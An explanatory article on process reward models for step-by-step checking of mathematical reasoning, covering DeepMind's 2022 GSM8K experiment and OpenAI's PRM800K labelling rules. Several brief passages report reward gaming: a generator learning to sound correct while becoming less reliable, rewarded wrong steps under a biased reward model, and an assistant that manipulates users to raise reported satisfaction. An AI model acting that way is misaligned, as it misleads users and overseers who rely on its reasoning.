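# Process reward models and how well they preserve step-by-step human review of reasoning

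## What a process reward model is and what it replaces

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that reads a worked solution one step at a time and, after each step, outputs a probability that the step is correct. Researchers train it on step labels, which are judgments of individual steps made by people or an automatic procedure, and then use it in place of a person to check reasoning. Most of the research concerns mathematics, because an answer key makes it easy to check a final answer but not the reasoning behind it.

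A PRM takes over an old job, that of a teacher who checks an exercise line by line and stops where the argument breaks. Two research groups paid reviewers to do this, mainly to find the earliest wrong step, called the first error. At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, gave annotators a problem, a reference solution and a solution written by a language model, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something false or that the writer would have to undo to reach the correct solution. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 step labels, the dataset PRM800K, and for most of the collection ended each task at the first wrong step.

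Nobody can check by hand every solution that current methods produce. To test their finished model, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, or 930,000 in all, whereas their human-labeled training set covered roughly 75,000. At five minutes each, reading the test solutions would take 77,500 hours, or nearly forty years of full-time work. Training a model can require even more verdicts. In one DeepMind training method, the language model wrote 96 candidates for each next step, over as many as 15 steps, and the method used the reward model's scores to choose which one to keep. One pass through the 7,118 training problems could require about ten million verdicts. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that direct human evaluation costs more as reasoning grows longer, and that on expert-level problems,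 evaluators may need a model's help to find errors.

A process reward model (PRM) amortizes expensive judgements of reasoning steps by learning from them once, as training labels, and then imitating them on any number of new cases. Yang and colleagues describe this as a move from one human judgement per training example to a reusable evaluator that applies the same standard to many. After training, a PRM scores every step of a solution in a single pass through its network. Human labels were too expensive for the comparisons Lightman and colleagues wanted to run on small models, so they used their large PRM to label the training data. The small models therefore imitated a model that was itself imitating people. Each round of imitation can lose some of the original judgement. Fidelity here means how closely a reward model's step verdicts match those of a careful human reviewer.

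### Steps, answers and reward models

Developers can prompt or train a language model to write out its working before it gives an answer. Uesato and colleagues treated a solution as a sequence of steps on separate lines, with the final answer on the last. The OpenAI group trained their generator, the model that writes the solutions, to keep to such a format so that a program could split its output reliably. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that splitting at line breaks can separate things that belong together, especially in program code, and that a process reward model may then mark down a valid partial step because of the split.

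A reward model scores the text that another model, the generator, produces. Researchers can sample many solutions to one problem and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the generator unchanged. They can also use the scores to train the generator by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring solutions more likely.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict only whether a solution's final answer is correct. Its labels take almost no effort to produce, since a program can compare the answer with the key, and every part of a solution gets the same label. Process supervision labels each step. Uesato and colleagues picked out an especially bad solution that shows the difference. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote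 that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", and multiplied by two to get 12. An outcome label marks this solution as correct because the answer is right, but a human reader would object to the second line.

Outcome labels also lose information when a mostly sound solution reaches a wrong answer. Suppose a solution has nine sound steps and then an arithmetic slip. The outcome label marks the whole solution "wrong", and the ORM has to learn from many such examples which step was at fault. Lightman and colleagues think this difficulty explains much of the advantage they found for step labels. On hard problems most sampled solutions contain an error, so another "wrong" label adds little, whereas step labels show how many steps were sound and where the error occurred.

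### The formal definition

Let the problem be $x$ and the steps $s_1, \ldots, s_T$. After step $t$ the PRM computes

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_1, \ldots, s_t)\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The input stops at step $t$, so a PRM of this kind can score a half-written solution. With a label $y_t$ of 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled steps:

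$$L = -\sum_t \big[\, y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \,\big].$$

An outcome reward model (ORM) uses the same loss as a process reward model, but with one term for the whole solution instead of one for each step (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Math-Shepherd*).

If a PRM scores the three steps of a solution 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30, and the reviewer accepted the first two and rejected the third, the three terms of the loss are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.36. If the reviewer accepted the third step as well, its term is 1.20, and training pushes its score up. Over a large dataset, the loss is smallest when $r_t$ equals the share of "correct" labels among steps of the same kind. A PRM therefore learns to predict the labels it was trained on, whether or not a human supplied them.

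The label $y_t$ needs a convention for steps after an error, because a step that follows validly from a false one is neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes, meaning the problem and all the steps so far, and counts every prefix that contains an error as wrong. Uesato and colleagues did the same in 2022, labelling each step by whether the steps so far were correct. The OpenAI group supplied no labels after the first error, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) needs only the position of that error. In each case the PRM's task reduces to finding the first error, if there is one.

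### From step scores to a choice of solution

To rank whole solutions, the step scores must be combined into one number, most commonly by multiplying them. In the example this gives $0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.30 \approx 0.28$, which can be read as the probability that all three steps are correct. The other usual rule takes the minimum, here 0.30. The two results are close when one step is much worse than the rest, but the rules can rank solutions of different lengths differently. A twenty-step solution with 0.97 at every step has a product of 0.54 and a minimum of 0.97, while a three-step solution with 0.90 at every step has a product of 0.73 and a minimum of 0.90, so the product favours the short solution and the minimum favours the long one. Lightman and colleagues noted the product's bias against long solutions but kept it because the best and worst of the four scoring variants they tried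 differed by less than one percentage point.

The product and minimum rules both assume that each score measures correctness so far. Some PRMs instead learn from rollout labels, which an automatic procedure makes by finishing a solution several times from a given step and counting correct final answers. Their scores estimate value, the probability of reaching the correct answer from that point, so each score already reflects all the earlier steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that the last step's score alone worked better for these PRMs, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human labels or a language model's verdicts.

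The standard test of such a ranking is best-of-N. The generator writes N solutions to each problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the result is the share of problems where the picked solution's final answer is correct. This result cannot exceed the share of problems where at least one of the N answers is correct. Researchers usually compare it with a majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer and needs no reward model.

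Best-of-N is easy to run and close to what users want from a PRM, but it is an awkward measure of fidelity to human review. It checks only the final answer, so it would count Tyrion's twelve masks as a success. A PRM that gave that solution a low score, as a careful reviewer would, would gain nothing, and it would lose a point if it then picked a tidier solution with a wrong answer. Tests such as ProcessBench measure fidelity more directly by comparing a model's judgments with first errors that people have marked.

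When the scores are used for training, they are usually applied step by step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reward for step $t$ as $\log r_t$. The rewards for a whole solution therefore sum to the logarithm of its product score, about $-1.27$ in the example. A generator that earns more reward is thus writing solutions that the product rule ranks higher. The textbook also warns that if the PRM rewards steps for looking plausible, the generator may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

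### Where human judgement can be lost

Between the careful reviewer and the PRM's score on a new solution there are four places where the judgement can change.

Human reviewers can make mistakes. Before the main phase of labelling, Lightman and colleagues gave candidates 30 test questions and required them to agree with the researchers' own labels only 75% of the time. When the DeepMind group had two raters mark the same solutions, their labels differed widely. Among solutions from one model that reached the right answer, 4.8% contained a wrong step if both raters had to mark one, and 18.0% if one rater was enough. Zheng and colleagues expect human review to become less reliable as problems get harder, because a reviewer who cannot follow an unusual but valid argument may mark it as wrong, and the PRM will learn to do the same.

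Step labels can be accurate by their own definition and still contradict a human reviewer, because the label source may apply a different standard. Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) likewise uses the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far. A reviewer checks whether the step itself is correct. Under the first standard, a wrong step has high value if a strong model usually recovers from it, and a correct step has low value if the problem is too hard for the model.

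No PRM reproduces its training labels exactly, and its errors can be biased in one direction. The large OpenAI model was slightly biased towards approving steps. When OpenAI used the model to label data for smaller models, it corrected for the bias by counting a step as wrong whenever the model gave "negative" a probability above 20%.

The solutions that a process reward model scores may differ from the ones reviewers labelled. The labels in PRM800K are for solutions written by a version of GPT-4. Wang and colleagues think this partly explains why a model trained on it did worse than theirs on solutions from smaller open models, though their training set was also four times larger. During reinforcement learning, new solutions grow less like the labelled ones, because training changes the generator while the labels stay the same.

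### A worked illustration

Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 160 steps and found that their automatic labels matched in 86% of cases. For a rough estimate of how these losses combine, suppose a PRM matches such labels on 90% of new steps, an illustrative figure, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The PRM agrees with the human verdict when the label matches the human and the PRM matches the label, which has probability $0.86 \times 0.90 = 0.774$. It also agrees when neither matches, because there are only two possible verdicts, and this has probability $0.14 \times 0.10 = 0.014$. In total, the PRM would agree with the human on 0.788, or about 79%, of steps.

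That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the PRM's departures from its labels are independent of the labels' own errors. If the PRM departed from its labels only on steps where the label was wrong, it would agree with humans 96% of the time. If it departed only where the label was right, agreement would be 76%. Real errors also cluster. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that in human preference data, where people choose the better of two responses, disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous cases. If all the errors in the example fell on the hardest 40% of steps and were independent within that group, overall agreement would rise to 83%. But on the hard steps, where a reviewer would be most useful, agreement would be 57.5%, not much better than chance.

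### Random and systematic label errors

The harm done by label errors depends on their pattern as well as their rate. Suppose 14% of labels flip at random, regardless of the step. A PRM with plenty of data learns the average, so it scores correct steps 0.86 and wrong steps 0.14. A cut-off at 0.5 still separates them, and the PRM is more accurate than its training labels. Now suppose the 14% of labels that are wrong all fall on one recognisable kind of step, such as wrong steps that don't spoil the final answer, which the label source always marks as correct. The PRM learns to mark them as correct too. Its agreement with humans stops at 86%, and more labels from the same source will not raise it.

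Experiments on reward models that score whole responses and are trained on human preference labels support the first half of this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the training labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Accuracy was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half, 0.722 with three quarters and 0.532 with all of them, where guessing would give 0.5. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped preference labels and likewise found little change in performance up to a point, although the models' confidence shifted.

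That shift matters more for a PRM than for a model that only compares two responses, because the PRM's step scores are multiplied together. With the 14% random flips above, a sound solution of sixteen steps scores $0.86^{16} \approx 0.09$. A three-step solution that goes wrong at the end scores $0.86 \times 0.86 \times 0.14 \approx 0.10$, so it ranks higher even though the PRM judges every step in both solutions correctly. The minimum rule would rank this pair correctly, with 0.86 for the sound solution and 0.14 for the flawed one.

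The case about systematic error rests more on argument than on measurement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when raters' condition while rating biases their choices in a consistent direction, a reward model learns the bias because standard training does not remove it. It also cites evidence from supervised learning that a larger dataset does not reliably help. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found its models robust to a systematic distortion, but only to a shift in how raters calibrate their scores. A rater who marks everything a little generously can still rank better work above worse, but a label source that approves a whole class of wrong steps cannot separate them from correct ones. Training a generator against the resulting PRM then rewards it for producing more of those wrong steps.

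## DeepMind's grade-school mathematics experiment of 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of step and outcome supervision on a task in ordinary language. Most earlier comparisons used algorithmic tasks, such as sorting lists of numbers, which need no human data. The group used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers and worked solutions written by people. They used only one dataset because each additional one would have required finding and training new raters. All their models started from the same language model with 70 billion parameters.

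The group measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that a method gets wrong, which a program can count. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step, which the group needed human raters to estimate. The group measured them separately because it was most interested in errors that an easy check misses. For example, a school could automatically throw out every solution with a wrong answer, but students would still see solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

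### How the reviewers worked

Reviewers marked the first major mistake in each solution, either a false statement or a step that the writer would have to undo to reach the correct answer. The second criterion lets a reviewer reject a true statement if the solution can't succeed from there. That judgment depends on whether success is still possible, whereas a rollout label depends on how often a particular model succeeds from that point.

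Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the qualification test, which required them to find the first major mistake in at least three out of four solutions. The test used only solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed unanimously. For 20% of the training problems, the researchers collected labels from two raters. They then discarded all labels from four raters who agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time, having found that these four were usually wrong when they disagreed. This removed about a fifth of the data and left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels, or about six per solution. The remaining raters agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. The researchers note that this figure is slightly high because they had filtered the raters on the same solutions.

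Agreement was much worse on the solutions used to measure trace error, all of which had correct final answers. Two raters gave the same overall verdict on 87% of them, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.34, against 0.915 for the training labels. Most of these solutions are sound, so raters who accept nearly everything will usually agree. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues explain in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, a workshop version of the paper, that mistakes tend to be clear-cut when the final answer is wrong and can be quite subtle when it is right. On average across the ten models the group evaluated, at least one rater found a mistake in 13.6% of solutions and both did in 2.4%, so both objected to fewer than one in five of the solutions that either objected to.

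Some of those objections were wrong. The paper includes five randomly chosen solutions that raters marked as flawed even though the final answer was correct. The researchers say they would have accepted one, which a rater had rejected because of a blank line before the answer. In another, the marked step correctly works out that sixty cookies at ten cents cost $6, and its only visible fault is a tiny rounding error in the embedded calculator output.

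### The agreement matrix

The group trained the ORM on 96 sampled solutions to each training problem, with the outcome label repeated at every step, and the PRM on the reviewers' labels. They compared the models on a separate set of 162 solutions with 913 steps. Two raters had labelled each solution, and the researchers had settled disagreements themselves.

The agreement matrix compares four sets of verdicts on the same steps, pair by pair: the ORM's predictions, the PRM's predictions, the outcome labels and the human labels. The ORM's predictions matched the human labels on 85% of steps, but matched the outcome labels, the kind it had trained on, on only 77%. The group concentrates on this result in its discussion and says that both models learned to emulate step-by-step feedback, but it gives no figure for the PRM's own agreement with the human labels. The case for the human labels therefore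 rests on the error rates discussed below.

Human labels and outcome labels can conflict in either direction. In the face-mask solution, Tyrion's total of 12 was right but the second line was nonsense. If the final answer counts as a step, the human labels are "correct", "wrong" and "wrong", while the outcome labels are all "correct". When a solution reaches a wrong answer, its sound early steps get the outcome label "wrong" even though a reviewer accepts them.

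On every other step the two labels coincide, so the ORM's prediction matches both or neither. The eight-point gap therefore comes entirely from the steps where the labels conflict. Let $d$ be the share of all steps on which they conflict, and $a$ the share on which they conflict and the ORM matches the human label. Then

$$a - (d - a) = 0.85 - 0.77, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{d + 0.08}{2}.$$

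If the labels conflict on 20% of steps, the ORM matched the reviewer on 70% of those conflicts (14% of all steps). If they conflict on 30% of steps, it matched the reviewer on 63% of them (19% of all steps). Either way, it matched the reviewer more often than its own training labels, but by a smaller margin than the 85% figure alone suggests.

Part of that margin does not depend on the ORM being able to check steps. The ORM scores each step using only the solution up to that point, so its score cannot reflect an error in a later step. The best it can do is estimate how often solutions that start this way succeed. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) makes the same point about outcome-trained models in general, describing their scores for partial solutions as values. If most solutions with the same beginning succeed, the ORM scores the step above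 one half. This agrees with the reviewer, who sees nothing wrong yet, but contradicts the outcome label if the solution later fails.

The same mechanism can work against the ORM. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) says that outcome-trained models tend to underrate intermediate steps, because a later error can hide that earlier steps were correct. The size of this effect depends on how often the generator succeeds. After training on the human-written solutions, DeepMind's generator answered 59% of the test problems correctly with a single most-likely attempt, so a sound step usually led to a right answer. On problems where the generator fails nine times in ten, an ORM that accurately predicted outcomes would give low scores to sound early steps.

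An appendix to the paper reports the same comparison for the last step alone, when the ORM has the whole solution and no longer has to predict how it will end. There the human and outcome labels can conflict only when the answer is right and some step is wrong, because a fully correct solution cannot end in a wrong answer. Agreement was slightly higher for every pair in the matrix than it was over all steps. The ORM again matched the human labels more often than the outcome labels, so it must have marked as wrong more than half of the solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This is better evidence than the all-steps result that the ORM had learned to evaluate the reasoning. However, the sample has only 162 solutions, so each one accounts for 0.6 percentage points.

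### Why an outcome model might learn to check steps

Uesato and colleagues suspect that the outcome reward model (ORM) learned to check steps because this was easier to learn. To predict whether an answer such as "12" is correct without reading the working, the ORM would have to solve the problem internally. Spotting a wrong step in the working takes less computation, and on GSM8K a wrong step usually means a wrong answer.

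The DeepMind researchers caution that the result may hold only for this kind of problem, where the model finds the answer much harder to reach without the written reasoning. Wrong steps in mathematics also seldom lead to the right answer, so predicting whether the answer is right is nearly the same as judging the steps. In other settings, bad behaviour may improve the outcome. They give the example of an assistant that manipulates its users, which could raise the satisfaction they report.

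The explanation also implies that a more capable reward model could be a less faithful one. A model that can work out that Tyrion needs 12 masks could approve the solution by checking only its last line. Outcome training would not discourage this, since it labels every solution with the right answer "correct". The group did not test reward models of different strengths, so this is an inference from their explanation.

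*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the same idea into a training method. Its reward model writes out its thoughts, then judges each step and the whole solution, but training rewards only the verdict on the whole solution. According to the paper, the step verdicts should be good if predicting the outcome depends on tracking whether the steps are valid, because training then selects for thoughts that do so.

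### Three features of the design

The choice of problems affects the size of the gap. To make the most of a limited budget, the group had reviewers label three solutions per problem, and only for problems on which the generator's most frequent answer was wrong. They built the comparison set the same way. When the most frequent answer is wrong, the right one makes up less than half of the samples, so most of the labelled solutions should be failures. Failed solutions contain the sound early steps on which the two labels conflict, which lowers the ORM's agreement with the outcome labels. On a random sample of problems, the two labels would agree more often, and the gap would probably be narrower.

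The selection makes the last-step result harder to interpret too. An ORM that marked every final step as wrong would match most labels of both kinds on this set, including the human label in every Tyrion-like case, without detecting any mistakes. The ORM's high agreement suggests that it did better than this, but how much better depends on the share of failed solutions in the set. The selection also meant that the PRM was trained mostly on failed solutions, whose errors tend to be obvious, and on few of the subtle cases where a reviewer adds something to an answer key.

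With only 1,560 labelled solutions, the group started the PRM from the ORM's trained parameters and continued training at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a twentieth of the generator's rate. The PRM was in effect the ORM with a small correction from human labels. If the two give similar results, that may reflect their shared starting point as much as any equivalence between kinds of feedback. This does not affect the 85% figure, which concerns the ORM alone.

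When DeepMind trained a generator on the human-written GSM8K solutions, it started that generator's outcome reward model (ORM) from the generator's parameters. Such an ORM had only outcome labels, but it started from a model that had already learned to imitate correct human reasoning. DeepMind also trained ORMs that started from the original language model, and those offer a cleaner test of what outcome labels can do alone.

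### Errors in the answers and in the reasoning

The group used supervised training to teach some generators to imitate the human-written solutions, which the researchers count as process supervision. Final-answer reinforcement learning, the outcome-based alternative, began with a prompt of five worked examples. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. In two other methods, a reward model chose the solutions to train on, with the ORM picking a whole solution and the PRM picking one step at a time.

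At test time each generator wrote 96 solutions, and the group chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model. With a reward model, they added up the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer, took the answer with the highest total, and presented the highest-scoring solution that reached it. This weighted vote lowered final-answer error by about one percentage point compared with plain best-of-N, which takes the single highest-scoring solution.

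The low end of the range after each trace error is the share of solutions in which both raters found a mistake, and the high end is the share in which at least one did.

| Training of the generator | Choice of solution | Trace error, % (range) | Final-answer error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-example prompt only | Majority vote | not measured | 41.5 |
| Prompt, then final-answer reinforcement learning | Majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
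| Supervised | Majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Supervised, then final-answer reinforcement learning | Majority vote | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 20.2 |
| Prompt, then final-answer reinforcement learning | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Supervised, then final-answer reinforcement learning | ORM | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
| Supervised | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Supervised | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
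| Prompt, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

Final-answer reinforcement learning came within about a point of supervised training on final-answer error (23.5% against 22.3%), using one to four tokens of human-supplied label per question instead of hundreds. But its reasoning was worse, with a trace error of 19.8% against 11.4%. The face-mask solution came from this outcome-trained generator, and the group commented that such training does not encourage intermediate steps that make sense to a human reader.

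Choosing solutions with a reward model cut the supervised generator's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM. The group takes the ORM's result as further support for the agreement matrix. Trace error counts only solutions with correct answers, so a model that only recognised correct answers could not have lowered it much. The argument is good, but majority voting presents a random solution from among those with the winning answer, whereas the reward model presents the one it scores highest. A preference for conventional, tidy solutions would also lower trace error, without checking each line.

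The group concludes more broadly that low trace error requires either process-based feedback or a reward model that emulates it. They write in the introduction that every model trained directly on final answers had high trace error, 12.4% at best. But in their own results, a generator trained first on human-written solutions and then with final-answer reinforcement learning reached 3.7% when the ORM chose its solutions. The statement therefore holds only for generators that did not first train on those human-written solutions. For these, replacing the final-answer check with the ORM during training reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, and the group concludes that the ORM was providing an emulated form of step-by-step feedback.

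### What the ranges allow

The ranges in the table are not confidence intervals, so the overlap between nearly all of them shows little about which method is better. Each range shows how much the error rate depends on whether one rater or both must object for a mistake to count. A fair comparison applies the same rule to both methods. Adding the ORM to the supervised generator lowered the error rate from 4.8% to 0.6% when both raters had to object, and from 18.0% to 8.3% when one was enough. Supervised training also did better than final-answer reinforcement learning under both rules.

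The fall from 12.4% to 5.5% disappears when a solution counts as wrong only if both raters objected to it. Under that rule, reinforcement learning with the ORM did slightly worse, at 2.6% against 2.1%. Each figure comes from 200 solutions, so the difference is about one solution and shows no real disadvantage. When one objection was enough, reinforcement learning with the ORM did far better, at 8.4% against 22.8%. The whole improvement therefore lies in solutions on which the raters disagreed. The ORM may have removed subtle errors that one of the two raters missed, or untidy but valid steps that one rater wrongly rejected. The published rates are not enough to tell which. This is the comparison that used an ORM without a supervised generator.

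Sampling error also limits what can be concluded from the small differences. Trace error was 4.4% when the ORM chose the solutions and 3.5% when the PRM did, a gap of about two solutions in 200. Reinforcement learning gave a trace error of 3.8% with the PRM and 3.4% with the ORM, a gap of less than one solution. On this evidence, the 9,856 human step labels produced no measurable gain in the quality of the reasoning, but the experiment had little power to detect one, given the PRM's starting point and the small number of labels. Lightman and colleagues later ran a larger comparison on harder problems and found an advantage for step labels.

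The human labels showed some benefit on unfinished solutions. When the group used a reward model to choose the best continuation after every step, instead of choosing among finished solutions, final-answer error rose by about one percentage point with the PRM and three with the ORM. This is consistent with the PRM judging partial solutions better, but after inspecting the results, the first author attributed much of the loss to the fact that all 96 candidates for a step often contained the same mistake.

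### Beyond grade-school problems

The reward models' benefit largely disappeared when the group tested them, without further training, on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. On GSM8K, both models had cut final-answer error by about a third. On the MATH problems, majority voting with the supervised generator had a final-answer error of 67.6%, compared with 65.4% when the ORM was used to choose answers and 67.7% when the PRM was used. The group did not measure trace error on these problems, so it is unknown whether the ORM still agreed with human reviewers.

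Later evidence supports the warning about other domains. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measured how often models reached a right outcome through a faulty process, or the reverse, on two tasks. On 500 MATH problems, such mismatches were extremely rare for every model tested. When models had to choose the better of two responses and justify the choice in a written critique, they often chose correctly but gave flawed reasons. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the process in both tasks by comparing solutions with reference solutions and critiques with human ones, so it may have missed subtle errors in the mathematics. Even in mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen team found that solutions with correct answers and faulty steps become more common as problems get harder.

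## PRM800K: what the human reviewers were asked and what they recorded

DeepMind's experiment had too few human step labels to show whether they improved a model's reasoning. OpenAI's PRM800K has about eighty times as many, for solutions to problems from MATH. In a talk about the project, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) described these problems as high-school competition mathematics, ranging from pre-algebra to some simple calculus. OpenAI also released its instructions to reviewers, which define a wrong step. A model trained on the labels can learn only that definition, even if a careful reader would have judged the same solutions differently.

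### What the three labels meant

A reviewer gave each step one of three labels. A step was neutral if it was appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contained only computations that a person could easily verify. It was positive if it also made progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative. The dataset stores neutral, positive and negative as 0, 1 and −1, and the instructions for the main phase of the work called them Okay, Great and Bad.

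Positive and neutral steps differ only in usefulness. Neutral and negative (Bad) steps differ mostly in correctness, but a true statement could still be marked Bad. OpenAI told reviewers that verifying a step should take no more than about thirty seconds. They could use a calculator or quickly search for a theorem, but if they needed pencil and paper, they were to mark the step Bad because the model had not explained it well enough. A step that correctly condensed half a page of algebra into one line would be marked Bad, as would one that went in circles, wandered off topic or relied on a missing picture.

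Lightman argued that process supervision could favor reasoning that people can follow at every step, and a rule against steps that are hard to check serves that aim. But the rule complicates any measure of fidelity, because a −1 may mean "false" or "true but badly explained", and a PRM trained on these labels cannot learn the difference. In the main phase, reviewers also commented on machine-written explanations of the error and wrote their own if none fitted. The sample record that OpenAI published with the dataset contains only the ratings, not these explanations.

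OpenAI also treated failed attempts differently from DeepMind. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had reviewers reject a step if the writer would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. OpenAI's reviewers could mark a sensible attempt Great even if it would eventually fail, as long as the failure was not immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from such attempts. For example, a step that proposes factoring a quadratic with no rational roots could be a major mistake by DeepMind's rule and Great by OpenAI's, without either reviewer having made an error.

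OpenAI's instructions left the line between Great and Okay loose. One example asks for the last digit of $2^{10000}$. A solution that lists $2^1 = 2$, $2^2 = 4$, $2^3 = 8$ and so on makes progress at first, because it gathers evidence of a pattern, but it stalls if it continues for too long. OpenAI told reviewers to switch from Great to Okay at some point, which could reasonably fall anywhere between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$, and said they need not be completely systematic about such gray areas.

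Reviewers marked the final line of a solution Bad if the solution was incomplete, even when every earlier step was acceptable. OpenAI illustrated this rule with the equation $x^2 + x = 0$. Rewriting it as $x(x+1) = 0$ is Great. The next step, "if $x$ is not 0, we can divide by $x$", is Great or perhaps Okay, since it states nothing false. The answer $x = -1$ is Bad because the solution never considered the case $x = 0$. Some teachers would instead mark the error at the division step, where that case was dropped.

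Lightman and colleagues say the neutral label let them postpone deciding how to treat ambiguous steps, since anyone training a model can later count neutral steps as correct or as wrong. Counting them as correct removes the imprecise distinction between Great and Okay from the training data. But false steps are still mixed with true but hard-to-check ones, because reviewers labeled both −1.

### Two phases of collection

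In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, the generator proposed several candidates for each step and the reviewer rated them all. The solution continued from a candidate the reviewer had accepted. If the reviewer rated every candidate negative, they could write a step instead. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress toward the answer.

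For the second phase, OpenAI generated whole solutions in advance. Reviewers rated each solution step by step from the start and stopped at the first step they rated negative. They also rated some alternative candidates for that step, so the dataset includes ratings of different ways to continue from the same sound opening steps.

OpenAI's reviewers could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, whereas DeepMind's reviewers had seen both. Lightman and colleagues withheld the solution to avoid biasing reviewers towards one path, and supplied the answer because it could help reviewers clear up their own misunderstandings. Withholding the solution makes it easier for a valid but unusual argument to pass, which is useful for MATH, where many problems have several good solutions. It also makes the work harder for reviewers, who have to follow the argument without a solution to compare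 it with.

Reviewers could also see the correct answer. A reviewer who knows that the answer is 40,000 and sees a solution end in 320,000 knows there is a mistake to find. The PRM is trained to reproduce the reviewer's verdicts on the same steps without the answer.

### The greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000

OpenAI's sample record uses a problem about the greatest common factor of $20!$ (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The correct method is to factor both numbers into primes and multiply together the lower power of each shared prime. Since $200{,}000 = 2^6 \cdot 5^5$ and $20!$ contains $2^{18}$ and $5^4$, the answer is $2^6 \cdot 5^4 = 40{,}000$.

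The generated solution has sixteen steps and goes wrong at the third, which states that $200{,}000 = 2^5 \cdot 10^4 = 2^9 \cdot 5^4$. In fact $2^5 \cdot 10^4$ is 320,000. The reviewer rated the first three steps and four alternatives to the third:

| Step | Content | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the problem | 0 |
| 2 | Proposes factoring both numbers into primes and comparing them | 0 |
| 3, as generated | Factors 200,000 wrongly, as $2^9 \cdot 5^4$ | −1 |
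| 3, alternative | Notes that every factorial is a multiple of every number up to "it" | 0 |
| 3, alternative | Makes the same wrong factorization with a factor tree | −1 |
| 3, alternative | Suggests a factor tree for 200,000 without drawing one | 0 |
| 3, alternative | Notes that $20!$ is divisible by every prime up to 20 | 0 |

Both negative ratings are clearly correct. The other ratings show how much depends on the reviewer. Step 2 names the method that solves the problem, and the instructions allowed a rating of Great for a step that sets a direction, but the reviewer gave it 0, the same as a restatement of the question. The first alternative is false as written, since $3! = 6$ is not a multiple of 4, and a stricter reviewer could have given it −1. But it was evidently meant to cover only numbers up to 20, and the reviewer accepted it in that sense, which fits OpenAI's advice to focus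 on substance rather than nitpicks.

The review stopped there, leaving thirteen of the sixteen steps without a label. Steps 4 to 13 work out the prime factors of $20!$ correctly and don't use the wrong factorization. Step 14 correctly proposes taking the lowest power of each shared prime. Only the last two steps rely on the mistake, when they compare $2^9$ with $2^{18}$ and arrive at 320,000, which is too large to be a factor of 200,000. Under DeepMind's convention, all thirteen steps would have counted as incorrect. OpenAI left them out of the data, which avoids teaching a model that eleven sound steps are wrong but also gives it no example of how a reviewer would judge good work after a bad step.

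The whole task took 278 seconds, or about 40 seconds for each of the seven ratings. This presumably includes any time the reviewer spent explaining the error.

### Choosing and checking the reviewers

OpenAI could not use ordinary crowd workers. Lightman said that the group spent a lot of time deciding whom to recruit, and ended up with mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted work like a teaching assistant's for slightly more pay.

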